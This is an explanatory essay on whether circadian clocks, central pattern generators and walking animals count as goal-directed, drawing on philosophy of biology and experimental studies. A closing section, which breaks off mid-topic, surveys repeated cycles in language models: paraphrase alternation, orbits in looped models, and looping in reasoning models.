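An oscillator meets Nagel's condition at least as well as the governor does. Half-centres are two groups of neurons that take turns being active, and each group tires and recovers. Inhibitory connections link the fatigue of one group to that of the other, and without them the two could vary independently. A pendulum clock also meets the condition, because its gears and escapement link the spring's pushes to the pendulum's swing. Nagel's condition therefore gives no reason to exclude biological rhythms, but it doesn't distinguish them from ordinary machines either.

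Heylighen's requirement is simpler and works better. It excludes a marble at the bottom of a bowl and a pendulum hanging still, with or without a magnet, because neither needs energy to stay where it is. It admits a body clock, which needs ATP, and a walking animal, which needs food. But it also admits a pendulum clock with a wound spring and a candle flame that regains its shape after a puff of air.

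Whether that is a fault depends on which cases one wanted to exclude. According to Okasha, Mayr wanted to include the workings of a clock. Okasha himself doubts that goal-directedness is a natural kind whose members science can discover. Nagel had similar doubts in 1961. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), he pointed out that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always has an objective basis.

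It doesn't follow that a goal exists only where someone takes an interest in it. Bedau objects that some organisms may never be discovered by anyone, and they would still have goals. Caring about a marble also doesn't give it a goal. But the first premise is easier to defend as a definition of a weak kind of goal-directedness, which flames and pendulum clocks also have, than as an account of what people usually mean by a goal.

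### What is the target?

Even in the weak sense, the second premise is incomplete until someone says what the system converges on. A body clock could converge on at least three things: the loop of states itself, a particular phase relation to the day, or an effect of the rhythm, such as being awake when there is food.

The easiest target to defend is the loop, the usual cycle of clock protein concentrations. After a disturbance that isn't too large, the concentrations return to this cycle, even in constant darkness. If the loop is the target, a clock that has returned to it three hours late has recovered completely.

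If the target is the right time of day, the same clock fails in darkness, because nothing corrects its timing. With the daily light correction used earlier for jet lag, the three-hour error falls to about 43 minutes after five days and 9 minutes after ten, so only the clock and the light cycle together have a target time.

Convergence is a property of this larger system as a whole, but only the clock adjusts. If a drug shifts the clock, the clock moves back into line with the light. If a flight shifts the light cycle, the clock again moves to match it.

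*Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* also requires the direction to come, or appear to come, from the system. It contrasts a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can use the wind to travel against it. Masking is like the leaf, since the animal's behaviour follows the light. Entrainment is more like sailing, because the clock's own phase determines whether light advances or delays it.

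A timing target can also be inside the animal. For example, when one leg of a running cockroach is disturbed, the other legs bring it back into step.

Effects further along the causal chain are harder to assess. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which swim up and down over the day. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light around them roughly constant, because experiments with artificial lamps could show that they follow it. Okasha suggests the benefit is probably something that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. If lamps at night drive the plankton down when no predators are about, the plankton still restore the light level around them, so light is the better candidate for a target.

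The same kind of experiment can distinguish other candidate targets. When O'Leary and colleagues added a current to a model neuron, its calcium returned to the set level but its bursts stayed slower. So the neuron converges on a calcium level, and only indirectly on a rhythm. But if a rhythm always produces one effect, which always produces another, no disturbance will show which of them is the target. Okasha thinks choosing one link in such a chain is partly a matter of convention.

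Temperature compensation can be explained without convergence, although a clock that keeps its period in heat and cold may look like strong evidence of a goal. When opposing reactions cancel, a warmed clock runs at the same period as before, perhaps round a different loop, without first departing from that period and then returning to it. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* recognises control that acts before a disturbance can drive a system off course, as well as control that corrects errors afterwards. Compensation might be control that acts beforehand, but it isn't what the first premise describes.

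### A cycle or a state?

Many goals are states that a system reaches and then keeps, such as a room at 20 °C. A rhythm never stops at one state, so it is less clear that it can have a target. The return map removes most of this difficulty by representing a steady gait as a fixed point. Someone who observed a walker only when the right foot landed would see it reach a state and stay there.

When researchers observe a rhythm also determines which errors they can see. Suppose they check a clock with a 24-hour period at noon every day, in constant darkness. A clock that is on time shows the same state each noon, and a clock that is three hours late shows a different state that also repeats. Every point on the loop is a fixed point of the map from one noon's state to the next, and a push along the loop moves the clock to a new fixed point. If the period is 24.5 hours, the loop has no fixed points,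 and the observed state moves gradually round it.

When a typical clock entrains to daylight, its noon map has one stable fixed point on the loop and one unstable one, and almost every starting phase leads to the stable one. If the researchers instead recorded the clock at its own daily peak, they would see the same point in darkness and in daylight and miss the difference.

How one describes the system therefore partly determines whether the target is a cycle or a state, but not whether errors shrink. One also has to say in which variables a system converges. For example, Reimann and Bruijn's model walker recovers fully from a push only if its state excludes its position in the room.

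### Guidance from outside

Babcock and McShea explain convergence differently. In their view, a small entity behaves persistently and plastically because a larger physical structure around it, which they call a field, guides it. A sea turtle uses the Earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched, and wherever a current carries the turtle, the field can guide it back. The turtle's brain is essential, but they call mechanism alone "blind" because it contains no information about which way the beach lies.

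A field must be outside the entity it guides but can be inside the organism. For example, signals from the suprachiasmatic nucleus could be a field for the clocks in other tissues. In one case that Babcock and McShea cite, researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and then changed the electrical state of its body. The worm grew a head at each end and did so again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed.

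An entrained clock fits this view fairly well, because the information about when dawn comes has to enter from outside, and daylight surrounds the animal wherever it goes. But the theory requires a field to stay stable for a long time compared with the changes it guides, and daylight changes as fast as the clock does. The daily schedule does stay stable, so the field would have to extend over time as well as space.

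Clocks in constant darkness are a harder case for the theory. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea discuss organisms, though not clocks, that have lost their outside guidance. A dung beetle normally rolls its ball away from the dung pile in a straight line by following light from the sky. When experimenters cover its eyes, its movements become more aimless. A bacterium outside a food gradient keeps swimming and tumbling, but in no consistent direction. Babcock and McShea conclude that both organisms have become less goal-directed but have more agency, by which they mean control over themselves.

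By the same reasoning, moving a mouse from daylight into darkness would make its clock less goal-directed and give the mouse more agency. Babcock and McShea welcome such conclusions. They don't think more agency is always better, and point out that a bacterium that never enters a food gradient will starve. A free-running mouse may likewise be active at the wrong time of day.

This verdict is right about the clock's timing but not about the form of its oscillation. The blindfolded beetle loses its course, but the clock in the dark still returns to its usual cycle after a disturbance, with no outside signal setting the size of its swings. A central pattern generator on its own does the same within a second or two.

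Babcock and McShea argue that a purely internal guide would be too fragile. If a beetle's brain contained a fixed list of every muscle contraction needed to walk away from the pile, one stumble could ruin the journey. But a system without an outside field to guide it need not follow a fixed list. In the model of two half-centres, the two groups guide each other. Each group's activity depends on its own current fatigue and the other group's, so an error in one burst alters the next one and soon dies away.

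They could reply that the whole circuit is a field for each neuron in it. Their theory is broad enough to allow this. It treats a cell as a field for its own parts, and even counts the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field because caribou herds move towards areas with fewer of them. But if a system's own interacting parts can be its field, the free-running clock has guidance too, and the theory gives no reason to call it aimless. A narrower but useful part of the theory still holds. A system can restore relations among its own parts without help, but it can't match something outside itself without receiving information about it.

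### Scoring the four systems

The proposal about optimizing systems also offers three ways to compare them. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can survive, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that acts and a part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, while a tree has almost none. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change makes the system converge just as reliably on a different target. A few changes to the robot's memory can make it move the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball in a valley settle halfway up the slope.

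These scores for the four systems are judgements based on the experiments described earlier, not measurements.

| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated clock | High for the loop, none for time of day | Low | Moderate |
| Clock under daylight | High for the loop, moderate for time of day | Moderate | High with lamps, very low with the sun |
| Central pattern generator | High for the order of bursts, lower for their speed | Low to moderate | High |
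| Walking animal | High until it falls | Moderate | High |

The isolated Kai clock has low duality because each of its proteins both acts on the others and is acted on by them. Its retargetability is higher than one might expect, since replacing one amino acid in KaiC can change the period several-fold. In a bacterium, this requires changing at most three letters of the gene. An animal would need such a change in all its clock cells, much as a tree would need new DNA throughout to grow leaves of a different shape.

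Daylight makes the clock more robust by correcting its timing, as long as the day isn't too short or too long for the clock to follow. It also increases duality, because one part of the system now sets the time and another follows. Whether an entrained clock is retargetable depends on what the system includes. If it includes a laboratory lamp on a timer, someone can turn the timer's dial a few degrees and the clock will settle at a new time, which isn't possible when the light comes from the sun.

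The half-centre model of a pattern generator can be retargeted by strengthening the inhibition between its two groups of neurons. This slows the rhythm, but small errors still fade at the same rate per second, so the new rhythm is as stable as the old one. In a real circuit, neuromodulators can change the strength of connections without rebuilding the circuit. Two equal half-centres have almost no duality, while the crab's pyloric circuit has more because it is divided into a pacemaker and followers.

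The walking animal withstands the widest range of disturbances, from electrical stimulation of a paw to a sideways shove. It has only moderate duality, because its springy legs make some of the corrections that one might credit to the nervous system. It is easy to retarget, as the experiments with robotic knee braces showed. McGeer's machine can also settle into a new gait, but only after a change to its body or the slope it walks on.

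A pendulum clock scores well on all three measures. It regains its normal swing after a knock, and its spring and escapement are easy to tell apart from the pendulum they drive. Many such clocks have a nut below the weight that adjusts the pendulum's length. Lengthening the pendulum by 1% makes the clock lose about seven minutes a day, and it then keeps the new rhythm as reliably as the old one. An isolated body clock does no better by these measures, so if it has a goal and the pendulum clock has none, the difference can't lie in how well they recover from a disturbance.

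## Are they goal-directed by what they were selected for, represent or regulate?

If a body clock has a goal and a pendulum clock has none, the difference could lie in how the body clock evolved, what it represents, or whether some part of it detects and corrects errors.

### A word from clock research

Colin Pittendrigh, one of the founders of clock research, introduced the word "teleonomic" in 1958 for the end-directedness of organisms. Biologists distrusted the older word, teleology, because it suggested that evolution itself had an aim or that a future end could cause the events that led to it. Pittendrigh hoped the new word would show that "the recognition and description of end-directedness" did not commit biologists to treating ends as causes. *Teleonomy* (Hennig, 2011) traces the word's history.

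In a letter to Ernst Mayr, quoted in Information Philosopher's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, he said he wanted to be able to mention, "without offense", the end-directedness of "a perfectly respectable mechanistic system". A paper by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on purposeful machines had influenced him because it showed that engineers could build a machine with a purpose without assuming that the purpose drove its parts. He also thought that biologists had confused what caused a system to arise with what makes it work now.

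The word was older than Pittendrigh realised. Hennig found that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 to describe what people habitually try to do, without claiming that a hidden trait makes them do it.

Pittendrigh's use of "teleonomic" leaves the main question open, because a biologist can describe a body clock as directed towards keeping step with the day without knowing what makes the description true. Hennig considers this an advantage, since the description can still hold if an explanation turns out to be wrong. Later writers, most thoroughly Mayr, built an explanation into the word's meaning.

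### Programs and end points

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, calls a process teleonomic if it is goal-directed because of a program, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls the process. The program exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. The program must also specify an end point. As Okasha reads Mayr, the process stops when it reaches that point. A salmon's migration, for example, stops at the stream where the fish hatched.

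Rhythms don't stop in this way. Parts of each cycle do end, as the clock's night does at dawn and a leg's swing does when the foot lands, but Mayr distinguished a goal from a mere ending, and one of his examples of a mere ending is the day that follows a night. The body clock differs from that example because it keeps passing from its night state to its day state even in constant darkness. Still, its state at dawn only leads to the next part of the cycle. The foot's landing is a slightly better candidate for a goal, because a leg that meets an obstacle changes its path and still lands, but the landing also starts the next step.

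A more natural place to look for the end point is in a larger activity. A cat walks to its food and then stops. In Pittendrigh's experiments, a population of fruit flies emerged from their pupal cases in a daily rhythm, but each fly emerged only once, so its clock helped to time a single event with an obvious end.

Mayr allowed the end point of a teleonomic process to be "a physiological function", and Okasha lists the regulation of body temperature among the processes that Mayr counted as teleonomic. But a living mammal never finishes regulating its temperature. Either this example fails Mayr's test or an end point can be a condition that a process maintains, in which case a steady rhythm can have one too. The second reading is more charitable to Mayr, but it leaves the program as almost the only thing that distinguishes a goal from mere repetition.

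A program is easiest to find in the nerve circuits. Mayr described "somatic programs", which genes help to build but which then work independently of the genes. His example was a male turkey's courtship display, which the bird's nervous system controls. A central pattern generator fits this description well.

The Kai clock is harder to classify, because its three proteins keep time in a test tube without any DNA. Mayr wrote that the inherent properties of a molecule are not a program, although a combination of molecules can form one. The Kai proteins are a combination, but it is hard to find any instructions in the tube beyond the proteins' own properties. McGeer's machine walked down a ramp with almost no control, so some of the stability of an animal's gait may also come from mechanics rather than a program.

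More generally, biologists infer the program from the behaviour, as Mayr acknowledged, so they can't use the program to decide which behaviour is goal-directed. Okasha adds that the genome is a poor example of a fixed set of instructions, because cells use their genes in response to their surroundings. Mayr did allow for "open" programs that experience can alter, which would cover a walker who adapts to a new treadmill. But it is then unclear what behaviour an open program would exclude.

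Mayr's view separates the body clock from the pendulum clock, though less cleanly than it seems to. He once counted human artefacts such as loaded dice as teleonomic, but later decided that they were only analogues. Yet he also held that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition and that biology and computing use "program" in the same sense. This makes a digital watch, which has a program, harder to exclude than a pendulum clock, which has none.

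### Function and goal

Selection might be enough to make these oscillators goal-directed, even without a program. On the standard theory, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. But more things have functions than goals. Okasha points out that one can ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not a process or a behaviour.

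A behaviour can have both a goal and a function, and the two can differ. Wright's example was plankton. He took the goal of their movement to be constant light, but thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen levels vary with sunlight. Okasha considers that unlikely, but he accepts Wright's main point that a function can be something that merely varies along with the goal.

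Okasha rejects another of Wright's suggestions, that the function can be a later consequence of the goal. Suppose a behaviour achieves g, which causes an advantage c. If c improves the animal's chances of reproducing, so does g, and g can equally well be called the function. Goal and function are therefore clearly distinct only where something can break the link between them, as a lamp does for the plankton.

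Selection can also shape a daily behaviour for the benefit of a different organism. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws on the tip, where it is more likely to be eaten by a sheep, which the fluke must enter to complete its life cycle. Okasha uses this case to argue that an organism can be treated as having a single overall goal only if its traits work together. The infected ant does not meet this condition, because its foraging benefits the ant itself but its evening climb benefits the fluke.

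### Do well-timed clocks help organisms survive?

Experimenters have directly measured the advantage of a clock whose period is close to the length of the day. In 1998 Ouyang and colleagues grew mixtures of cyanobacteria whose clocks had different free-running periods, about 25 hours in the normal strain and about 23 and 30 hours in two mutants. In 22-hour days the 23-hour mutant outgrew the normal strain, and in 30-hour days the 30-hour mutant did. All the strains grew at about the same rate when kept separate.

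The reversal is the most convincing part of this result, because if the mutations had simply made the cells sick, the mutants would have lost at every day length. The separate cultures suggest that a mismatched clock does little harm to cells until they have to compete.

Woelfle and colleagues followed this up in 2004 by comparing cells with working clocks and cells with disrupted ones. The cells with working clocks outcompeted the others in cycles of light and darkness, but their advantage disappeared in constant light. In this species, then, a rhythm has to match something outside the cell to be valuable, and organising the inside is not enough.

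This affects which goal one attributes to the clock. Behaviour alone suggested that its target was the loop of states, but the cyanobacteria gained their advantage from the match between the clock and the day, which a clock cannot restore in constant conditions. An organism can also benefit without a strong self-sustained loop. The bacterium *Rhodopseudomonas palustris* barely sustains a rhythm in constant conditions, but its *kaiC* gene still helps it grow in 24-hour cycles.

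Dodd and colleagues found a similar reversal in *Arabidopsis* in 2005. They grew two mutants, one with a period of about 21 hours and the other with a period of roughly 27 to 32 hours, in 20-hour and 28-hour days. Plants whose clocks matched the day contained more chlorophyll, fixed more carbon, grew faster and survived better. This suggests that the advantage of a matched clock comes from better photosynthesis, although growth and survival are only parts of reproductive success.

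The mouse study came closest to natural conditions. Spoelstra and colleagues (2016) released mice into six outdoor enclosures. In the starting populations, half of the copies of one clock gene carried a mutation that shortens the free-running period. After 14 months, the share had fallen to 20%, so the ratio of mutant to normal copies had dropped by an average of about 9% a month. Mutant adults survived less well and fewer young mutants joined the population, and these two effects contributed about equally to the decline.

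Outdoor days always last 24 hours, so Spoelstra and colleagues could not test whether the mutants would outcompete normal mice in shorter ones. The gene makes an enzyme, casein kinase 1ε, that also acts outside the clock, and some of the harm may have come from that. Earlier outdoor work on mice with a damaged *Per2* gene, which disrupts the clock without changing its period, had found no selection against the mutation. Spoelstra and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the wrong period causes the harm, which is plausible, but the evidence from bacteria and plants is clearer.

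These experiments all measure an advantage in organisms alive today, but a selected function depends on what happened to their ancestors. For circadian clocks, we can fairly safely infer one from the other because the ancestors also lived with day and night, even if the days were once shorter. For walking, the argument is mostly that an animal unable to find food or escape is at an obvious disadvantage.

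A selected function also gives a standard for failure, which convergence alone does not. Some cats kept a limp after a second spinal operation. Selection didn't favour that limp, so one can say their spinal circuits were working badly rather than aiming at a limp.

### Does the clock represent the time?

In 2011 the philosopher William Bechtel argued that circadian clocks represent the time of day, because organisms use the clock's state to time their activities.

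It matters that the organism uses the clock's state, because a state can carry information without being used. A rock's temperature also indicates the time of day, but the rock does nothing with it. In a plant, the state of the clock helps determine when genes for photosynthesis become active. A clock can also be wrong, as in jet lag, when the organs that depend on it may act as though it were night in the middle of the day. A state that other parts of the organism use, and that can be right or wrong about the world, has much of what philosophers usually require of a representation.

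Several leading theories treat representations as states that can be accurate or inaccurate, and are meant to identify something distinctive of minds. The philosopher Alex Morgan argued in 2018 that such states occur in mindless organisms such as plants. If he is right, Bechtel can still claim that clocks represent the time, but this gives no reason to think that a clock has anything like a mind.

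A clock can represent the present time without representing a goal. Okasha thinks the most promising basis for real goal-directedness is an inner state that represents the goal, which the system compares with its actual state and then acts to match. The representation need not be conscious. A thermometer represents the temperature of a room, but a thermostat also has a setting for what the temperature should be.

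Such a setting is hard to find in the body clock. The phase at which the clock locks to the light follows from its free-running period and the shape of its response curve, and the earlier model of entrainment stored no preferred phase. One could call the response curve a representation of the target, but only in the loose sense in which the shape of a bowl represents where a marble will come to rest.

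### A circuit that estimates where the leg is

In 2002 Arthur Kuo proposed that a central pattern generator may estimate what the limb is doing rather than generate the commands that time muscle contractions. Using a simple model of a swinging limb, he showed that control without sensory feedback handles unexpected disturbances poorly, while control by feedback alone works poorly when the sensors are inaccurate. Combining the two works better, and the rhythmic circuit can then act as a filter for sensory information.

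The basic calculation combines a prediction with a measurement:

estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = prediction variance / (prediction variance + sensor variance)

Suppose the circuit predicts a leg angle of 10°, with a typical error of 2°, and the senses measure 14°, with a typical error of 4°. Squaring these errors gives variances of 4 and 16, so K, the weight on the sensory measurement, is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the best estimate is 10.8°. If rough ground raises the prediction's typical error to 4°, K becomes 0.5 and the estimate moves to 12°. K would range from near 0 with useless sensors, when the circuit would rely on its prediction, to 1 with perfect sensors, when the prediction would not matter.

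In 2021, Ryu and Kuo applied this idea to a simple simulated two-legged walker, in which the estimated state of the legs determined the commands to them. The walker was most stable and used the least energy per distance travelled when they set the balance between prediction and feedback to suit the amount of noise. They also showed that an estimator can be built from neurons arranged much as in classic models of pattern generators.

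Ryu and Kuo see fictive locomotion as a side effect. Without useful signals from the legs, the internal model keeps predicting movement, and its predictions keep generating commands. If the circuit only issues commands, its activity in an isolated spinal cord is a set of commands that no muscle carries out. If the circuit is an estimator, this activity is also wrong, because it indicates that a leg is moving when none is.

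The evidence comes from simulations, and a circuit that can be described as an estimator need not have evolved as one. The timer in cats that keeps running through missed bursts fits either interpretation. A stronger test would be to make an animal's sensory signals noisier and check whether its circuits come to rely on them less.

Even if Kuo is right, the estimate is of where the leg is, not where it should be, so the same gap remains as with the clock.

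Goals are easier to find in the whole animal. Okasha describes two tests proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. An action is goal-directed only if it depends on whether the animal still wants the outcome, and if it changes when it no longer produces that outcome. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer values is acting from habit. A cat that has lost interest in its food will presumably stop walking towards it, so the journey can pass the first test. The stepping pattern itself can't, because cats with a severed spinal cord still step on a treadmill, where stepping doesn't move them forward.

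Okasha thinks the second test is too strict for most animals. He also warns against reading plans into clever behaviour. Experiments show, for example, that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines in view when they take detours to reach prey, even though they seem to plan the route in advance.

### Which errors does the system detect?

A system can regulate a quantity without representing a goal. It only has to measure the quantity and use the measurement to correct it. A good test is to supply a false measurement. A system that regulates will then "correct" a quantity that was already right, while a system without a sensor won't respond.

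The body clock fails in this way when light is a false cue to the time. A light pulse early in the night delays a mouse's clock even if the clock was right. The shift depends on the clock's phase when the light arrives, so the system in effect detects a difference between its own time and the apparent time of day.

No comparable experiment points to a part of the clock that measures the amplitude of its oscillation. In the simplest model, the amplitude recovers without being measured, as it does in a pendulum clock. The clock therefore seems to regulate its timing but not its amplitude. Temperature compensation doesn't require measuring the period either, because the effects of temperature on opposing reactions can cancel out.

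The best-supported regulator in nerve circuits keeps calcium at a set level. This regulator controls activity rather than rhythm, and the evidence for it comes largely from models.

Walking animals give the clearest evidence of goal-directedness. Electrical stimulation of the paw makes a cat bend its leg as if to clear an obstacle, even though there is none. The experiments with robotic knee braces suggest that walkers can detect how much energy a gait uses, as well as when they stumble.

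This account distinguishes an entrained body clock from a pendulum clock, but not from a wall clock that sets itself by a radio signal. It is also hard to apply when the goal no longer exists. In Okasha's example, a salmon still seems to be heading for its home stream after the stream has dried up and can no longer supply feedback. Similarly, a body clock in constant darkness has no dawn to match. The account doesn't determine whether the clock's goal has lapsed until the light returns, or whether the clock still has the goal but can't pursue it.

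### Rhythms that help keep an organism going

If selection determines a clock's function, that function depends on events long past. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a 2025 preprint by Barandiaran and Rama, looks instead at what an organism needs now. A living body has to keep rebuilding and supplying itself, and each part relies on the others to work properly. The heart's function is to pump blood because the lungs, the liver and the rest of the body depend on it. That function includes pumping at an adequate rate, since a heart that beats far too slowly also fails to meet the body's needs.

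This suits rhythms well, because it gives them a correct speed. Breathing is probably the best example among the central pattern generators. The body fails within minutes if breathing stops, and the right rate depends on how much air it has recently taken in.

The circadian clock is a weaker case. Cyanobacteria without a working clock can live and compete well in constant light, so the rest of the cell does not depend on the clock as a body depends on its heart. The clock matters more in a cycle of light and darkness. The same three Kai proteins could have a function in a cell but not in a test tube, where nothing depends on them and a mixture that ran too slowly would not be failing at anything.

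Barandiaran and Rama set stricter conditions for goals than for functions. They argue that a goal cannot simply be an attractor, because any state a system ended in would then be its goal, and the system could never fail to reach it. Every animal's main goal would be to die. A goal also stops attracting an animal once the animal achieves it, whereas an ordinary attractor continues to attract a system that has reached it.

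They therefore set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

1. The goal starts to shape the behaviour at some point. Someone who finds a banknote in the street was not walking there to find it, but bending down to pick it up is aimed at the note.
2. The animal adjusts to disturbances and can switch to another method, such as a different route when a road is closed.
3. Success or failure makes a difference to what follows. After success the animal moves on to something else. After failure it tries again, tries differently or gives up.

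The third requirement excludes what Barandiaran and Rama call "loopy or blind repetitions", such as a faulty washing machine repeatedly running the same program. A free-running clock and an isolated pattern generator look much like this. The clock recovers from disturbances, but it keeps running after it completes a day, and being three hours late has no effect on the next cycle. The requirement allows repetition that is necessary for the goal, as when someone knocks on a door several times. Steps towards a destination are repetitions of this kind, and they end when the walker arrives.

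Habits fall in between. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, so the habit maintains itself in a small way. Barandiaran and Rama compare a single habit to a parasite and think only a network of habits gives an animal goals of its own.

Barandiaran and Rama illustrate a clash between habit and goal with an experiment on infants aged 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it. The adult then hides it at place B in full view. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often searches at A again, and more trials at A make this mistake more likely. Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to the conflict between the practised movement to A and the goal of getting the toy. People who limp after leaving a split-belt treadmill may have a similar conflict between recently learned commands and ordinary walking.

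The account handles the infected ant well, since climbing into the path of a sheep does nothing to maintain the ant. It handles reproduction less well, because Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die, and it is hard to see how the journey maintains them. An account based on selection handles the salmon easily.

### The verdicts

Accounts of goal-directedness disagree often enough that there may be no single property for them to describe. Okasha gives three reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, biologists rarely use the term. Of the 14,105 articles he found by searching for "goal-directed" and "goal-directedness", only 198 were in biology journals. Second, the supposed examples have little in common. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream. Third, psychologists have found that people from an early age see purposes where there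 are none, so scientists may do so too.

He doesn't conclude that all talk of goals is mistaken, since some animals probably act on inner representations of what they want. But he thinks goal-directed processes do not form a natural kind unless they share some internal mechanism.

| What a goal requires | Circadian clock | Central pattern generator | Walking animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evolved program with an end point | Yes, if the end point can be a lasting condition | Yes, on the same reading | Yes, when the walk has a destination |
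| A selected function | Matching the day, with good experimental support | Probably producing useful movement | Probably getting the animal where it needs to be |
| A representation of the goal | No, at most a representation of the time | No, at most an estimate of the limb | Not for the gait, possibly for the destination |
| Detection and correction of errors | Yes for timing under daylight, not for the loop | For activity more than for the rhythm | Yes |
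| A role in self-maintenance, with success and failure | A function but no goal | A function but no goal, most clearly in breathing | Yes, as part of a larger action |

A function that a process was selected for is a goal only if the process also pursues that effect. The circadian clock does this in daylight, where it benefits from matching the day and corrects its timing to do so. In constant darkness, it still has the function but can no longer correct its timing.

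Walking does best on every account that requires more than a function, because the animal is usually going somewhere. A spinal cat on a treadmill, with no destination and no control from the brain, scores much like the circadian clock. The pendulum clock fails all five tests. It has no program, its makers chose its purpose, and although people read the time from it, it doesn't use the time itself and can't detect that it is slow.

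## AI systems that settle into a repeated cycle

Some AI systems also settle into repeated cycles, often without anyone intending it. The simplest examples come from language models, programs that continue a text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight language models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The models mostly alternated between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. In round 7 it called the filibuster a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority. In round 8 the words were "protection" and "overpowering", and in round 9 they were "safeguard" and "dominating" again.

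The team scored this pattern by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

periodicity = 1 − average difference between version i and version i − 2

The difference is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. On English sentences, the score was 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone isn't proof that the versions alternate. But the team also compared every round with every other, and the even-numbered versions were more like one another than like the odd-numbered ones.

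Wang and colleagues then tried to break the cycle in longer texts. In some attempts, they changed 5% of the text after every round, and in another, they instructed the model to use more varied grammar.

| Change | Periodicity without it | Periodicity with it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting words | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.77 | 0.62 |
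| Demanding more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The alternation also persisted under random switching among four prompts or four models. Different models therefore seem to favour similar wordings. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, made the versions differ more but did not stop the alternation. At still higher temperatures, the models produced nonsense.

The study's design may partly explain the result for temperature. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the team kept the most probable one, which would remove much of the added randomness. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened.

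Wang and colleagues think that the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so a model that mostly produces a few wordings will tend to return to the previous one. The best evidence for this is that the models settled into a three-step cycle when a two-step cycle was ruled out by requiring each version to differ from the previous two. Four other reversible tasks gave periodicity scores from 0.65 to 0.87. Translation scored highest, but this is weak evidence because a text translated back and forth alternates between two languages anyway.

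### Orbits inside looped models

Most language models pass each token through their layers once, but a looped model repeats some of its layers many times before choosing the next word. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. Its central block of four layers ran an average of 32 times during training. On every pass, the block receives the original input along with its own previous output.

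Geiping and colleagues followed the model's internal state, a long list of numbers for each token, from pass to pass. For many tokens, the state settled at a fixed point. For others, such as the "3" in a maths problem about a 3-egg omelette, it orbited. For a few, such as the first part of the word "wronged" in a question they labelled unsafe, it drifted steadily in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. The team suggests that the model might use orbits for arithmetic and drifts for counting passes, but they examined only selected examples and did not test either idea.

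Orbits were rare when Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran Huginn on a standard set of school maths problems for *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Only about 0.02% of tokens failed to reach a fixed point. This rose to 0.14% when the prompt began with a long description of the assistant's character, and 2.8% of the problems then contained at least one such token.

These percentages depend on thresholds the team set by hand. A token counted as having reached a fixed point if, for 90% of the passes, its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its final state, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so the state could keep circling within that angle and still count as fixed. The team therefore showed only that large orbits are rare.

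Blayney and colleagues compared four looped models in most detail. Three converged, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. They also pointed out that a fixed point of the whole loop is a cycle within it. Once the block's output stops changing, each layer's output also stays the same from pass to pass, but the layers' outputs differ from one another, so the state goes through the same series of points on every pass. Similarly, a steady gait is a fixed point when measured once per landing, although the body moves through a cycle between landings.

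Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied whether the oscillations help the model, using much smaller looped models that solve puzzles such as sudoku. FPRM overshoots its solution on alternate sides as it approaches, much as McGeer's walking machine took steps that were alternately too long and too short. HRM spirals toward its solution, typically turning about 4° per step. These oscillations are generally damped.

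Near the solution, the oscillation mostly wastes time. When Park and Rusch removed it from FPRM's state once and let the model continue, the model settled sooner and gave the same answer. The oscillation may be useful earlier in the calculation. Halving it from a point before the answer had stabilised lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, while halving it afterwards had no effect. As a control, they removed a similar amount of motion in a direction that didn't oscillate, which lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.9-point loss runs from 0.6 to 13.1 points and overlaps with the control's interval, so the evidence that the oscillation is useful is suggestive at best.

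### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and sometimes they get stuck repeating the same passage. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

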